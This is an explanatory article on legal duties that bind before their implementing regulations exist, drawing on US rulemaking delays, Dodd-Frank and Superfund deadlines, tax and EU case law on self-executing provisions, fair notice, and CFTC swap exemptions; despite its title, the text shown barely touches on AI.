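# Interim legal duties that bind before implementing regulations exist, and their use for AI

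## Why a legal duty can arrive before its detailed rules

An interim legal duty binds people before the detailed regulations meant to go with it are written. It arises when a legislature imposes an obligation now and leaves a regulator to work out the particulars later. Banks, chemical makers, website operators and biology laboratories have all been subject to such duties, as have, more recently, the developers of the largest AI models. The arrangement follows fairly directly from the way modern states divide the work of making law, though it looks odd from outside because it asks people to obey a law whose details nobody has settled.

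### Who writes what

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. An implementing regulation, which Americans usually call a rule, is a detailed binding rule that a government agency writes under power given by a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2014) quotes the formula that a valid rule binds people and courts "to the same extent as a congressional statute".

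Guidance, which includes the memoranda, manuals and bulletins in which an agency explains how it reads the law, is weaker than regulations. Agencies have no set legal procedure for making it, according to the law library at Loyola University New Orleans. An agency can therefore issue or withdraw guidance quickly.

Suppose a legislature requires every warehouse that stores lithium batteries to keep "an adequate fire plan". That sentence is the statute. A rule that the plan must cover sprinklers, exits and a yearly drill would be the implementing regulation, and a leaflet with a model plan would be guidance. (European Union vocabulary can mislead here. An EU "regulation" is itself an act of the legislature, and the finer detail comes in delegated and implementing acts.)

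Legislators leave detailed rules to agencies mainly because agencies know more about the subject. In *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), an empirical study of timing in US rulemaking, Gersen and O'Connell argue that Congress rarely specifies the content of agency decisions because doing so would lose the expertise that made delegation attractive. Congress can more easily control the date, so a typical US act combines a broad command with an order to the agency to finish its rules within a year or two.

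### How long a rule takes

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the default steps for making a federal rule. The agency first publishes a notice of the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice gives the time, place and nature of the proceeding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2021). The agency then takes public comments, answers them and publishes the final rule. It cannot enforce a rule it has not published, and the rule generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication, according to the Office of the Federal Register.

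Other intervals add to the delay. The Administrative Procedure Act sets no minimum comment period, but a standing executive order recommends at least 60 days, and White House reviewers generally take up to 90 days over the rules they examine, according to the *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme. Together, the three intervals can come to 180 days, not counting the time needed to draft the rule and read the comments. One proposal on greenhouse gases drew more than 50,000 comments.

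*Agency Delay* (2018), a Congressional Research Service report, cites two studies of how long rulemaking takes. Gersen and O'Connell found an average of 511 days. A later study by Jason and Susan Webb Yackee found that agencies finished half of all rules within 13 months, but that a quarter took 41 months or more. Those slow rules matter more than the average to anyone drafting a statute, because nobody knows on the day of enactment which rules will be slow. The clock in such studies usually starts when the agency publishes its proposal, so the figures leave out the months or years of preparation before that.

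Many acts bind nobody until the regulator has finished its rules, but this leaves the regulator in control of whether the law ever operates. *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* (Bertelli and Doherty, 2019) notes that an agency's failure to meet a statutory deadline can extend to never issuing the required regulation. If warehouses are catching fire this year, legislators have a decent reason to want some duty in place this year, but warehouse owners must then guess what "adequate" means and bear the consequences if they guess wrong.

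### What counts as an interim duty

An interim duty can be described by four things: whom it binds, what it requires, when it ends, and what happens if the rules never come. In the battery example, the duty might require warehouse operators to keep an adequate fire plan until the regulator's rules take effect. Drafters most often leave out the fourth, though it can make two acts with identical commands work very differently. Without the rules, the duty might continue indefinitely as written, or it might lapse. The legislature might also have written a harsher rule to take over on a set date, as Congress did for hazardous waste in 1984.

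People often confuse the interim duty with the interim final rule, a regulation that an agency puts into force before taking comments. Newman writes in a glossary of rulemaking terms that agencies often use such rules when a statute gives them little time. The agency writes the detail into the interim final rule, so the rule normally ends an interim duty. The two are still related, because tight deadlines push agencies towards interim final rules, and Gersen and O'Connell found that deadlines and these rules go together. Courts allow interim final rules only for good cause and have held that a deadline alone is not enough, though they have been more forgiving when the dates were very tight and the statute particularly complicated.

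An interim duty may be as vague as a voluntary commitment, but the people under it cannot opt out. If the warehouse owners' trade association promises that its members will write fire plans, the promise covers only those who made it, and they can generally drop it when it becomes inconvenient.

### Three dates that people run together

An act has an effective date, when it becomes law; a compliance date, when people must do what it requires; and an enforcement date, when the authorities can punish those who have not. Legislators sometimes set all three for the same day. When the dates differ, the usefulness of an interim duty depends on the gaps between them. The hypothetical timetable below for the battery act assumes that the regulator takes 511 days, the average, to turn its proposal into a final rule.

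| Day | What happens | Where the warehouse owner stands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The legislature passes the act | No duty |
| 30 | Effective date: the regulator gains its powers | No duty yet |
| 180 | Compliance date | Must have an adequate plan |
| 200 | The regulator proposes its rule | Same duty, plus a hint of what is coming |
| 365 | Statutory deadline for the final rule; the regulator misses it | Same duty |
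| 450 | Enforcement date | Risks a fine for an inadequate plan |
| 711 | The regulator publishes the final rule | Knows what the plan must contain |
| 741 | The final rule takes effect | Must follow the rule |

The interim duty lasts 561 days, from day 180 to day 741. An owner who does nothing during the first 270 days breaks the law but cannot be fined. For the remaining 291 days, even an owner who tries in good faith to comply can be fined under a standard that the regulator has not finished defining. The legislators intended neither situation, since they planned for the rule to arrive 85 days before the first possible fine.

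In practice, the gap between a law's passage and its enforcement can be much longer. The REAL ID Act of 2005 set federal standards for state identity cards and required federal agencies to stop accepting cards that didn't meet them. *Compelling Compliance* (Sylvester, 2024) gives the most recent enforcement deadline as 7 May 2025, almost 20 years after the act passed and 17 years after its first compliance deadline.

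### How often regulators run late

The hypothetical regulator above finished its rule 346 days after the deadline, which is not unusual in the United States. The best-documented case is the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform that became law on 21 July 2010 and required nearly 400 sets of rules, including rules on swaps. Many were due by the law's first anniversary. InvestmentNews' *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary* (2011) reported a projection that regulators would miss 131 deadlines by that date, 105 of them within three weeks.

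The law firm Davis Polk & Wardwell made the projection and kept counting for years. The figures below come from ThinkAdvisor's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report on Law's Key Elements* (2012), which summarised the firm's tally for the end of 2011, and from the firm's own *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2012), *Dodd-Frank Three-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2013) and *Dodd-Frank Four-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2014).

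| Date of count | Rulemaking deadlines passed | Of these, no final rule yet | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2011 | 200 | 149 | 74.5% |
| 18 July 2012 | 221 | 136 | 61.5% |
| 15 July 2013 | 279 | 172 | 61.6% |
| 18 July 2014 | 280 | 127 | 45.4% |

The percentage of missed deadlines fell as regulators finished late rules, because Davis Polk counted a deadline as missed only until the final rule came out, however late. Between the last two counts only one more deadline passed, but the number of passed deadlines with a final rule rose from 107 to 153, so nearly all of those 46 rules must have been late. The table is therefore a good measure of how much of the act still lacked detailed rules on a given day, but a poor measure of how often regulators met their deadlines. Four years after enactment, regulators had not even proposed 96 of the 398 required rules.

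The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had the same trouble a generation earlier, under many more deadlines. *Superfund* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, examined the 1986 amendments to the Superfund law on toxic-waste sites, which set 150 deadlines for regulations, reports and inspections by various bodies. By 15 September 1988, 62 deadlines had passed, and the responsible bodies had missed 35 of them (56%), 22 by six months or more. EPA alone had 40 deadlines due by the end of March 1989, and the auditors expected it to meet 17. EPA officials often blamed staffing and money, with some justification, since the agency's new database listed about 800 deadlines across all the environmental laws. EPA's record did not improve much under the next big statute, the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, where it missed 256 of the 338 deadlines (76%) that a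 later audit examined.

Government-wide estimates of how often agencies meet statutory deadlines differ widely. For rulemakings from 1988 to 2003, Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies met the deadline in 26.99% of cases. Atherley's *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (R Street Institute, August 2015) found that they met 47.4% of 2,684 deadlines between 1995 and 2014. Counting methods probably explain part of the difference. Atherley counted interim final rules and several hundred less common types of action as successes, and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt where the recorded dates were imprecise. In both studies, agencies were late more often than on time. Atherley's yearly rates ranged from over 70% in 2000 to under 35% in 2011, when the first Dodd-Frank rules and many health-reform rules fell due together.

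Stricter deadlines probably wouldn't shorten the wait for detailed rules by much. Gersen and O'Connell estimated that a deadline speeds up a rulemaking by around 100 days on average. The average rule would still take more than a year, and many statutory deadlines allow only 12 months. Deadlines can also draw resources away from other work. The small federal agency that handled Superfund's health studies told auditors that it was taking staff and money from health work without deadlines to do tasks that had them. Even so, the auditors found that it had missed, or was likely to miss, four of the five health-related deadlines they examined.

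A missed deadline usually has no automatic consequence. Someone has to sue, and a court can order the agency to act but cannot dictate the rule's content. Atherley describes how a union and the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned the workplace-safety regulator in 1993 to limit hexavalent chromium, which is hazardous to workers who inhale it. They lost one lawsuit over the delay, Public Citizen and another union won a second in 2002, and the rule followed in 2006. Agencies met nearly 80% of court-imposed deadlines in Atherley's data, but courts tend to set those deadlines after years of waiting.

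### Judging what a duty achieved in the meantime

Since a gap between a duty and its detailed rules is normal, the useful comparison is between what people did under the bare duty and what they would have done with no duty. An interim duty may change conduct. It may be a dead letter because people ignore it or the regulator suspends it. Or it may lock in a poor definition if a temporary limit or wording stays in force after better information exists. A duty that people obey can still lock in a poor definition, so these outcomes can overlap.

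The 1986 Superfund amendments contain a small example of each, though not all of them are interim duties in the strict sense. According to an EPA specialist, every state submitted its inventory of underground storage tanks on time. The task was finite, and there were few states to check on.

Businesses holding listed dangerous chemicals had to notify their state by 17 May 1987. EPA thought that up to 1.5 million should have done so, and its preliminary estimates of compliance ranged from 5% in one state to 70% in another. EPA had issued its regulations and guidance for this programme on time, so missing rules do not explain the shortfall. Low compliance with an interim duty therefore does not prove that a lack of detailed rules caused it, and a fair assessment also needs to check whether compliance improved once the rules arrived.

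EPA itself had written the poor definition. Congress had ordered the agency to rewrite the scoring system used to decide which waste sites qualify for cleanup, and to use the new version from 17 October 1988. The old version left out contamination of the food chain, among other things. EPA was not ready. Its officials did not expect the new criteria to take effect before spring 1989, and the agency planned to keep using the old ones until they did. It expected to re-evaluate some of the sites it had already assessed.

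## When a statute binds without regulations: the legal tests

A statute that orders a regulator to write rules may bind people before the rules exist or only afterward, and legislators often don't make clear which they meant. Lawyers call a provision self-executing if it binds without any regulation. Much of the US case law on this question comes from tax disputes, where a missing regulation can be worth millions to one side.

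### The Bank Secrecy Act

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in October 1970 to make banks keep records and report some transactions that might help investigators trace criminal money. The act took effect on 1 May 1971. The Treasury issued its regulations on 31 March 1972, effective that July, according to the trial court's opinion in *Stark v. Connally*. In the 14 months before then, the act was in force but no bank risked a penalty under it, though older Treasury regulations already required some reports of large cash transactions.

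In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that penalties attached only to breaches of the Treasury's regulations, so if the Secretary of the Treasury did nothing, "the Act itself would impose no penalties on anyone". An early bill would have compelled the Secretary to make banks copy every cheque they handled, but the version Congress enacted required only the copies he found to have a "high degree of usefulness". Until he made that finding, nobody could know whether banks had to copy any cheques. His original regulations covered all cheques, but a task force then cut the requirement back to those over $100.

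This affected the outcome because the banks and their customers were challenging the act as an unreasonable search. The trial court had struck down the domestic reporting provisions because it found they let the Secretary demand reports of virtually any transaction, even personal cheques. The government replied that courts should judge the regulations, since only people who broke those could face a penalty, and the regulations required reports only of cash transactions over $10,000. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the regulations as reasonable.

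*Shultz* is weak authority on timing because the remark was background to an argument about searches and concerned penalties, which differ somewhat from duties. It does settle the easy case, where every penalty depends on a regulation and so nobody has an enforceable duty until the regulation exists.

### Whether or how

Statutes that state the duty themselves and also call for regulations are harder. Milada Neumann, a Venezuelan, died in 1990 and left half her estate, which included about $20 million of property in New York, to two grandchildren. Congress had taxed generation-skipping bequests like these since 1986. It had also told the Treasury that it "shall prescribe such regulations as may be necessary or appropriate", including regulations for people who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States. The Treasury proposed those only in December 1992 and finished them three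 years later, and neither version covered 1990. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) demanded about $2 million anyway, and the estate argued that no tax applied without regulations.

In *Estate of Milada S. Neumann v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1996), the U.S. Tax Court held that a tax was due before its regulations existed. Judge Tannenwald reasoned that a tax must wait for regulations that determine whether it applies, but not for regulations that determine only how to calculate it. He placed these regulations in the second group because Congress had imposed the tax itself and merely foresaw problems of allocation and calculation for foreigners. He contrasted *Alexander* (1990), where Congress had written that a limit on deductions would apply "only to the extent provided in regulations". The Treasury had issued none, so the limit did not apply.

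The logic is that a court can fill a "how" gap by ordinary interpretation and arithmetic, while a "whether" gap calls for a policy choice that the legislature gave to someone else. The Neumann estate made the case easier for the court by conceding that the bequests were of the taxed kind and not disputing the calculation. A taxpayer whose bill nobody could calculate without the regulations would have had a much better argument, because a large enough "how" gap starts to look like a "whether" gap.

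U.S. Tax Court judges found the line harder to draw in *15 West 17th Street LLC v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2016). A company had bought a New York property for $10 million, given a preservation trust an easement over part of it, and claimed a deduction of $64.49 million. The law allowed no deduction without a timely letter from the charity stating whether it had given anything in return. The letter the company received did not say. Donors did not need the letter if the charity reported the gift to the IRS "in accordance with such regulations as the Secretary may prescribe", but the Treasury had declined to issue any. It proposed some in 2015, received more than 38,000 comments, mostly hostile, and withdrew the proposal three weeks after the comment period closed. Meanwhile, the trust had amended an old return to report the gift, six years late.

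Eleven of the 17 judges ruled against the company. The main opinion rested on the word "may", which left the Treasury free to decide whether the exception should operate at all. It surveyed the whether-or-how cases without applying the test, and noted that the provision arguably had aspects of both. Judge Foley, writing for the six dissenters, drew on *Neumann*. He thought Congress had settled whether the exception applied and left the Treasury only the details of how a charity should file. The test therefore helps to organise the argument, but judges can still disagree about the result.

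Courts have also been more willing to apply a statute without regulations when doing so benefits the taxpayer. In *Occidental Petroleum* (1984), the Tax Court gave a company relief even though the Treasury had failed for eight years to issue regulations providing it, reasoning that Congress could not have meant to let officials defeat the law by doing nothing. The court reasoned the same way in *Hillman* (2000), but an appeals court reversed it because Congress had left the Treasury to choose which situations deserved relief.

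| Case | What Congress wrote about regulations | Result without them |
|---|---|---|
| *Occidental Petroleum* (1984) | Treasury "shall prescribe regulations" adjusting the tax | Relief applied |
| *Alexander* (1990) | Limit applies "only to the extent provided in regulations" | Limit waited |
| *Neumann* (1996) | Treasury "shall prescribe such regulations as may be necessary or appropriate" | Tax applied |
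| *Hillman* (2000, reversed 2001) | Almost the same words as in *Neumann* | Relief waited, on appeal |
| *15 West 17th Street* (2016) | "such regulations as the Secretary may prescribe" | Exception waited |

Judge Holmes, who agreed with the result in *15 West 17th Street*, wrote separately to question the whole line of cases. He argued that a statutory order to write regulations is directed at the agency, and that a court that guesses at their content is doing the agency's job without public notice or comment. In his view, the proper remedy is to sue the agency for unreasonable delay. If that view prevailed, fewer vague provisions would bind before regulations exist, and people who wanted a duty to take effect would have to sue the agency and then wait for it to write the rule.

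### One clause drafted both ways

In the warehouse example from the previous section, a small difference in wording separates the two results. Suppose the first draft of the battery act provides that every operator "shall keep an adequate fire plan" and that the regulator "shall issue such regulations as may be necessary to carry out this section". The second draft provides that every operator "shall keep an adequate fire plan, but only to the extent provided in regulations".

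Under the first draft, the regulations determine how the owner must comply. The owner must have a plan from day 180, the compliance date, and risks a fine from day 450. If the regulator never finishes the rule, the duty continues as written. Under the second draft, the regulations determine whether the owner has a duty at all, so the owner owes nothing until the rule takes effect on day 741, and never owes anything if the regulator gives up on the rule. The 561-day interim duty in the earlier timetable therefore exists only under the first draft.

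A third draft might require a plan "in accordance with such regulations as the regulator may prescribe". This wording is close to the phrase that divided the Tax Court, although that phrase qualified an exception and this one would qualify the duty itself. Legislators could avoid the argument by adding that the duty applies from day 180 whether or not the regulator has issued regulations.

### Small-business lending data

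Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act is a real example on a much larger scale. It requires lenders to collect and report data on credit applications from small, women-owned and minority-owned businesses, so that officials and community groups can spot discrimination and unmet need. The section took effect on 21 July 2011, and lenders asked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency that the Act created for consumer lending, whether they had to start collecting data that day.

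In *Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2011), a letter of 11 April, CFPB general counsel Leonard Kennedy told lenders' chief executives that their obligations under the section would not arise until the CFPB had issued regulations and those had taken effect. He reasoned that the data were sensitive, so Congress must have wanted privacy safeguards first. He also argued that if lenders started before the regulations, each would collect data in its own way and the results would be hard to analyse. Lenders would also have to reprogram their systems twice. He limited the conclusion to section 1071.

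Kennedy did not use the whether-or-how test, and it is not clear that it would have led him to the same answer. Congress wrote that the CFPB "shall prescribe such rules" as the section needs, which is nearly the *Neumann* formula. On that reading, lenders had to start asking applicants the questions in July 2011, and the rules would settle only the format. But Congress also told lenders to keep the resulting records in accordance with the CFPB's regulations, and it let the agency exempt any class of lender. The agency's later rules show how much that power covered. Its 2023 rule reached lenders that made at least 100 covered loans a year, and it counted businesses with revenue up to $5 million as small. The CFPB's *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) raised the loan threshold to 1,000 and cut the revenue limit to $1 million, so a lender making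 500 such loans a year has a duty only under the 2023 rule.

Still, a power to grant exemptions normally presupposes a duty to be exempt from. In *15 West 17th Street*, the general requirement applied in full even though the exception had not been written. Kennedy's practical reasons seem stronger than the textual case, because without common definitions the first years of data might well have been useless for comparing lenders.

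His letter promised that the agency would "act expeditiously". The CFPB held a field hearing in 2017 and proposed a rule in October 2021. By then, community groups had sued to compel it to act, according to a commentary on JD Supra. The agency issued the rule on 30 March 2023, one day before a court-ordered deadline (Westlaw Today, *Commercial Lenders*, 2023). Lenders then sued, and courts in three jurisdictions suspended the compliance dates for the parties before them. On 30 April 2025 the CFPB announced that it would not prioritise enforcement against the remaining lenders (Moran and Feighery, *CFPB Provides Supervision and Enforcement Reprieve on Small Business Lending Rule*, 2025).

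The CFPB's 2026 rule, published on 1 May, moved the compliance date to 1 January 2028 for every lender still covered. If that date holds, lenders will start collecting data 17 years and five months after Congress told them to. The delay also made it easier for the CFPB to narrow the rule. The agency reasoned that litigation and postponements had left few people relying on the 2023 version, so narrowing it would not meaningfully change anyone's current obligations.

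The 2011 letter and the 2026 rule both cite the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 as precedent. Kennedy cited the Act's detailed regulations as a reason to wait. In 2026 the agency cited the Act's modest start, which would have been the more useful lesson in 2011. The Federal Reserve issued regulations within a year, and they required relatively little data from relatively few lenders.

### A treaty right without its directives

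European courts reached a similar distinction in a different way. The treaty that founded the European Economic Community required member states, by the end of a transitional period that expired with 1969, to remove restrictions on nationals of other member states who wanted to set up in business or a profession. The Community's Council was meant to make this easier by adopting directives, which instruct member states to reach a result through their own laws, but it had adopted none that opened the legal profession.

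The Belgian bar refused to admit Jean Reyners, a Dutchman with a Belgian law degree, because Belgian law, with few exceptions, reserved the profession for Belgians. His case reached the European Court of Justice as *Jean Reyners v Belgian State* (1974). The argument against him was that the treaty article stated only a principle, which directives had to put into effect.

The judges disagreed, holding in *Jean Reyners v Belgian State* that the treaty imposed an obligation to reach a precise result. The planned measures were meant to make that result easier to reach, but the obligation did not depend on them. It was precise because it required equal treatment, so a national court had only to hold Reyners to the same requirements as Belgians, with no further policy to settle. Directives could still be useful for matters such as recognising foreign diplomas. Six months later, in *Judgment of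 the Court of Justice, van Binsbergen, Case 33/74* (1974), the European Court of Justice gave the same direct effect, meaning that individuals can rely on the provision in national courts, to the freedom to provide services.

*Reyners* is a limited precedent for interim duties because it gave a private person a right against a state. The court later held, in *Marshall* (1986), that a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on private people. An EU regulation can, because it applies directly. But in *Monte Arcosu* (2001), the court refused to let individuals rely on provisions of a regulation that left member states discretion they had not yet exercised, which is close to the American "whether".

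### Fair notice

A duty can be binding but too vague for the government to punish a breach of it. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a law to give people fair notice of what it forbids before the government penalises them, and courts apply this requirement more strictly when the penalty is criminal. The Supreme Court applied it in *FCC v. Fox* (2012) when it set aside findings against two broadcasters because the Federal Communications Commission had tightened its indecency policy after their programmes aired.

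The fair-notice defence can remove a penalty while leaving the regulator's interpretation in force. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted EPA's interpretation of its rules on disposing of toxic chemicals but cancelled a $25,000 fine because the company could not have worked out that interpretation beforehand. The company had notice of the interpretation from then on.

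Businesses are entitled to less notice of what the law requires when the government enforces the bare words of a statute. Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's computer systems three times in 2008 and 2009, causing more than $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The Federal Trade Commission sued under a statute that bans "unfair" business practices, and Wyndham objected that no rule had told it what security to provide. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), another appeals court let the case proceed. Because the court would be interpreting the statute directly, Wyndham was not entitled to know the regulator's standards with certainty. It was enough that Wyndham could foresee a court finding its conduct covered, which it could easily have done after the second break-in.

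Under the first draft of the battery act, an owner with no fire plan would therefore have a hopeless fair-notice defence. An owner whose plan covered exits and drills but left out sprinklers would have a decent one, at least until the regulator published something on sprinklers. Legislators can write similar protection into the act through a good-faith compliance standard, which accepts a reasonable reading of the act until the rules exist. A separate question, which California's courts have faced over privacy law, is whether a regulator may start enforcing on schedule when its rules are late.

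### Whose reading fills the gap

For 40 years US courts followed *Chevron* (1984), under which a judge who found a statute ambiguous accepted the regulator's reading if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still give weight to the regulator's view, particularly if the regulator adopted it around the time the statute was enacted and has kept it since. If Congress has given the regulator power to define a term or fill in details, the court checks that the regulator stayed within that power.

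The end of *Chevron* deference matters less during the interim period than it might seem, because informal guidance rarely earned that deference. A leaflet on what counts as "adequate" never bound a judge. A court asked today whether section 1071 has bound lenders since 2011 would interpret the section for itself and give Kennedy's letter whatever weight its reasoning deserved. The letter would carry more weight because it is early and the agency has never departed from it. If the court still disagreed with Kennedy, lenders who had followed his advice would have a very strong fair-notice defence against penalties for past conduct.

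The larger change comes when the regulator issues its rule. A warehouse owner who has followed a reasonable reading of "adequate" for 561 days can now argue that the regulator's different reading is wrong, whereas under *Chevron* the regulator's reading only had to be reasonable. Legislators can protect the future rule by requiring a plan that is "adequate, as the regulator defines it by regulation". But that wording makes it easier for a court to conclude that no duty exists until the regulator defines the term. To get both an early duty and a protected rule, legislators would have to write that "adequate" has its ordinary meaning from day 180 and that the regulator may define it more closely later.

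## Fixed start dates and the exemptions that followed in US finance

The simplest way to create an interim duty is to set a start date in the statute that applies whether or not the regulator has finished its rules. Congress has often done this in finance, but it has also given financial regulators broad powers to grant exemptions, so a regulator that is not ready by that date can usually suspend the duty. Some of these suspensions have lasted about two years and others more than two decades.

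### Swaps and the two-part date

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something such as an interest rate or the price of oil. An airline might use one to fix its fuel costs. Before the 2008 financial crisis, US law left most swaps unregulated. Title VII of the Dodd-Frank Act gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) authority over security-based swaps, which depend on things like the shares or bonds of a single company, and gave the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) authority over nearly all the rest.

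Under section 754 of the Act, a provision that required a rulemaking would take effect no sooner than 60 days after the agency published its final rule. Every other provision would take effect 360 days after enactment, on 16 July 2011. Congress thus specified whether a provision could take effect before its regulations existed, which tax judges had been left to infer from phrases such as "shall prescribe".

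The CFTC was not ready. By 8 July 2011 it had issued 52 proposals and advance notices but only six final rules, according to its 14 July order in the Federal Register (2011). The order sorted Title VII's provisions into four categories.

Category 1 covered the provisions that expressly required a rule, including registration, capital and margin requirements for swap dealers (firms that make a business of trading swaps with customers). Section 754 already delayed these provisions, so nobody needed relief from them.

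Category 2 caused most of the difficulty. Its provisions needed no rule of their own, but they used terms such as "swap" and "swap dealer" that the CFTC and the SEC had not yet defined. One provision required firms that hold customers' money for certain swaps to register with the CFTC. Another required swap dealers to have a chief compliance officer. These duties would have taken effect on 16 July, when the agencies had proposed the definitions but not finalized them.

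The statute defined terms such as "swap dealer" in outline and told the agencies to "further define" them, but the missing details decided who was covered. Firms that dealt in only a minimal quantity of swaps would not count as swap dealers, and the CFTC had to decide how much was minimal. An oil company that sold a few hundred million dollars' worth of swaps a year could not have known in July 2011 whether it needed a chief compliance officer. The agencies later set the initial threshold at $8 billion a year, which nobody could have worked out from the Act.

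The American Bar Association's derivatives committee argued that a provision that depended on an unwritten definition required a rulemaking, and so belonged in Category 1. This was a reasonable reading, because the missing definition determined whether the duty applied at all. The CFTC instead kept these provisions in Category 2 and suspended them by order. This mostly gave the agency more control, because a provision in Category 1 would have waited until the rules were finished, while a suspension could carry conditions and an end date. The CFTC suspended only the parts that depended on an undefined term, so a provision that covered both swaps and futures took effect for futures, the standardised contracts that the agency already regulated.

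The term "eligible contract participant" shows how Congress could have avoided the problem. It means, roughly, a party rich or expert enough to trade without the protections given to retail customers. The agencies had to define this term further too, but the law had already defined it for more than a decade. The CFTC therefore let new protections for retail customers in off-exchange currency trading, which had a history of fraud, start on time under the old definition.

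Category 3 provisions repealed the exclusions that had kept many energy, metals and financial trades outside the main derivatives statute. The repeal would take effect on 16 July, before the replacement system existed. Trade associations also feared that people might challenge swap contracts under old state gambling laws. The CFTC responded by extending an exemption it had written in 1993 for privately negotiated swaps, loosening the conditions so that standardised and centrally cleared trades could also use it.

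The Category 4 provisions took effect on 16 July without relief. They included revised core principles, which are broad standards for exchanges and for clearing organisations, which stand between buyer and seller in case one fails to pay. The Natural Gas Exchange objected that clearing organisations might have to change their arrangements once for the statute and again for the rules. The CFPB's general counsel had accepted much the same argument for section 1071 three months earlier. The CFTC rejected the objection because the principles gave each organisation reasonable discretion over how to comply until the agency wrote rules.

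### Exemptive orders and staff letters

The July order was exemptive relief, a formal act by which a regulator releases people from a statutory duty. Dodd-Frank authorised the CFTC to grant exemptions in order to prepare for the Act's effective dates, but the agency doubted that this power covered three of the Category 2 provisions: the chief compliance officer requirement, a duty to keep customers' collateral separate on some swaps, and a ban on unregistered clearing.

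For those three, the staff issued a no-action letter, the CFTC's *Staff No-Action Relief* (2011), promising not to recommend enforcement. This protection is weaker because a no-action letter leaves the duty in force, does not bind the commissioners, and does not stop private lawsuits. Trade associations asked the CFTC to block such suits over any provision that a letter covered, but it refused, reasoning that this would amount to the exemption it might have no power to grant.

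The July order was due to end when the definitions took effect, or on 31 December 2011 at the latest. The definitions were late again, so the CFTC extended the order in its *Amendment to July 14, 2011 Order for Swap Regulation* (2011) and again in its *Second Amendment to July 14, 2011 Order for Swap Regulation* (2012). When the second extension was about to run out, CFTC staff preserved the remaining relief in another letter, *Staff No-Action Relief* (2012).

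| Issued | Form | Latest end date | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2011 | Commission order | 31 December 2011 | First suspension |
| December 2011 | Commission order | 16 July 2012 | Definitions still unfinished |
| July 2012 | Commission order | 31 December 2012 | "Swap dealer" dropped from the relief, because the agencies had defined it in April |
| December 2012 | Staff letter | 30 June 2013 | Only the relief from the repealed exemptions remained |

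A suspension planned for five and a half months grew to almost two years, though it covered less as the rules arrived. The last two documents also let trading platforms continue past the end date if their registration applications were pending.

The agencies disagreed about whether to set an end date. The SEC (2011) announced that its interim relief, which let certain security-based swaps trade as before, would last until it adopted the definitions. Scott O'Malia, a CFTC commissioner, wanted the CFTC to do the same and called its December end date arbitrary. Several exchanges and trade associations agreed with him. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for strict financial regulation, supported the date, arguing that it would make the CFTC set priorities and finish its work.

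Better Markets probably had the stronger argument. Swap dealers began registering with the CFTC around the end of 2012, whereas dealers in security-based swaps did not have to register with the SEC until 2021. The SEC's market was much smaller, and regulating it may have seemed less urgent, so the comparison does not prove that the end date on the CFTC's order made the agency move faster. But the date required the CFTC to propose each extension, take comments and give reasons.

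### The Volcker rule

The Volcker rule, another part of Dodd-Frank, bans banks from proprietary trading, which means trading for their own profit, and limits their investments in hedge funds and private equity. Congress set it to take effect 12 months after the final regulations or two years after enactment, whichever came first. The ban took effect on 21 July 2012 because the regulations were late, and regulators did not adopt the final rule until December 2013.

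For nearly 17 months, banks were subject to a ban whose limits nobody had settled. A bank that buys bonds because it expects customers to want them looks much like one that is betting on the price. Congress had softened the problem by giving banks two years from the effective date to comply. In April 2012 the Federal Reserve said that it expected banks to plan in good faith during that time, and it later extended the period to July 2015. A bank making credible plans to comply could therefore keep a trading desk open without penalty.

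In VoxEU's *Full compliance?*, Jussi Keppo and Josef Korte describe how they tested whether banks acted early anyway. They collected ten years of quarterly data on all US bank holding companies and compared the banks that the ban would affect most with the others. The most affected banks were those with large trading books and large non-bank investments. A larger cut in trading at these banks after July 2010 would point to the Volcker rule, while an equal cut at every bank might have been caused by the crisis.

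The published paper, *Risk Targeting and Policy Illusions*, finds that the exposed banks did cut more, with a difference of 2.34% in the size of the trading book relative to total assets. Hedge funds, which the ban did not cover, grew over the same period, so the banks' cuts were not simply part of a wider retreat from trading. Several large banks also announced that they had closed proprietary trading desks or sold hedge fund stakes.

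The exposed banks' overall risk did not fall as a result. Banks in general moved further from default after 2010, but the exposed banks improved no more than the rest, and possibly less. The published paper found that the exposed banks made their assets riskier, which kept their total risk near its old level.

Banks also appear to have hedged less. Trading can protect a bank, because well-chosen positions gain when its loans lose money. At the most exposed banks, returns from trading and from ordinary banking moved more closely together, when they should have moved less closely if the banks had dropped their bets and kept their protective positions. The ban expressly allowed hedging, so banks seem to have cut some of the trading that Congress meant to leave alone.

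Conference slides by Chung, Korte and colleagues (2015), which share the published paper's title, added a theoretical model in which the rule raises banks' probability of default by 14% on average. The figure is based on how a bank that maximises shareholder value would respond to limits on trading, not on observed defaults.

The data end in 2013, so they cover about six quarters after the ban took effect and almost none after the final rule. Keppo and Korte therefore mostly measured how banks reacted to a ban they knew was coming. Large trading banks also faced tougher capital requirements in these years, which may account for part of the cut. The missing regulations do not fully explain the result on risk. As Keppo and Korte point out, the ban did not change banks' incentives to take risk, and a finished rule would not have changed them either.

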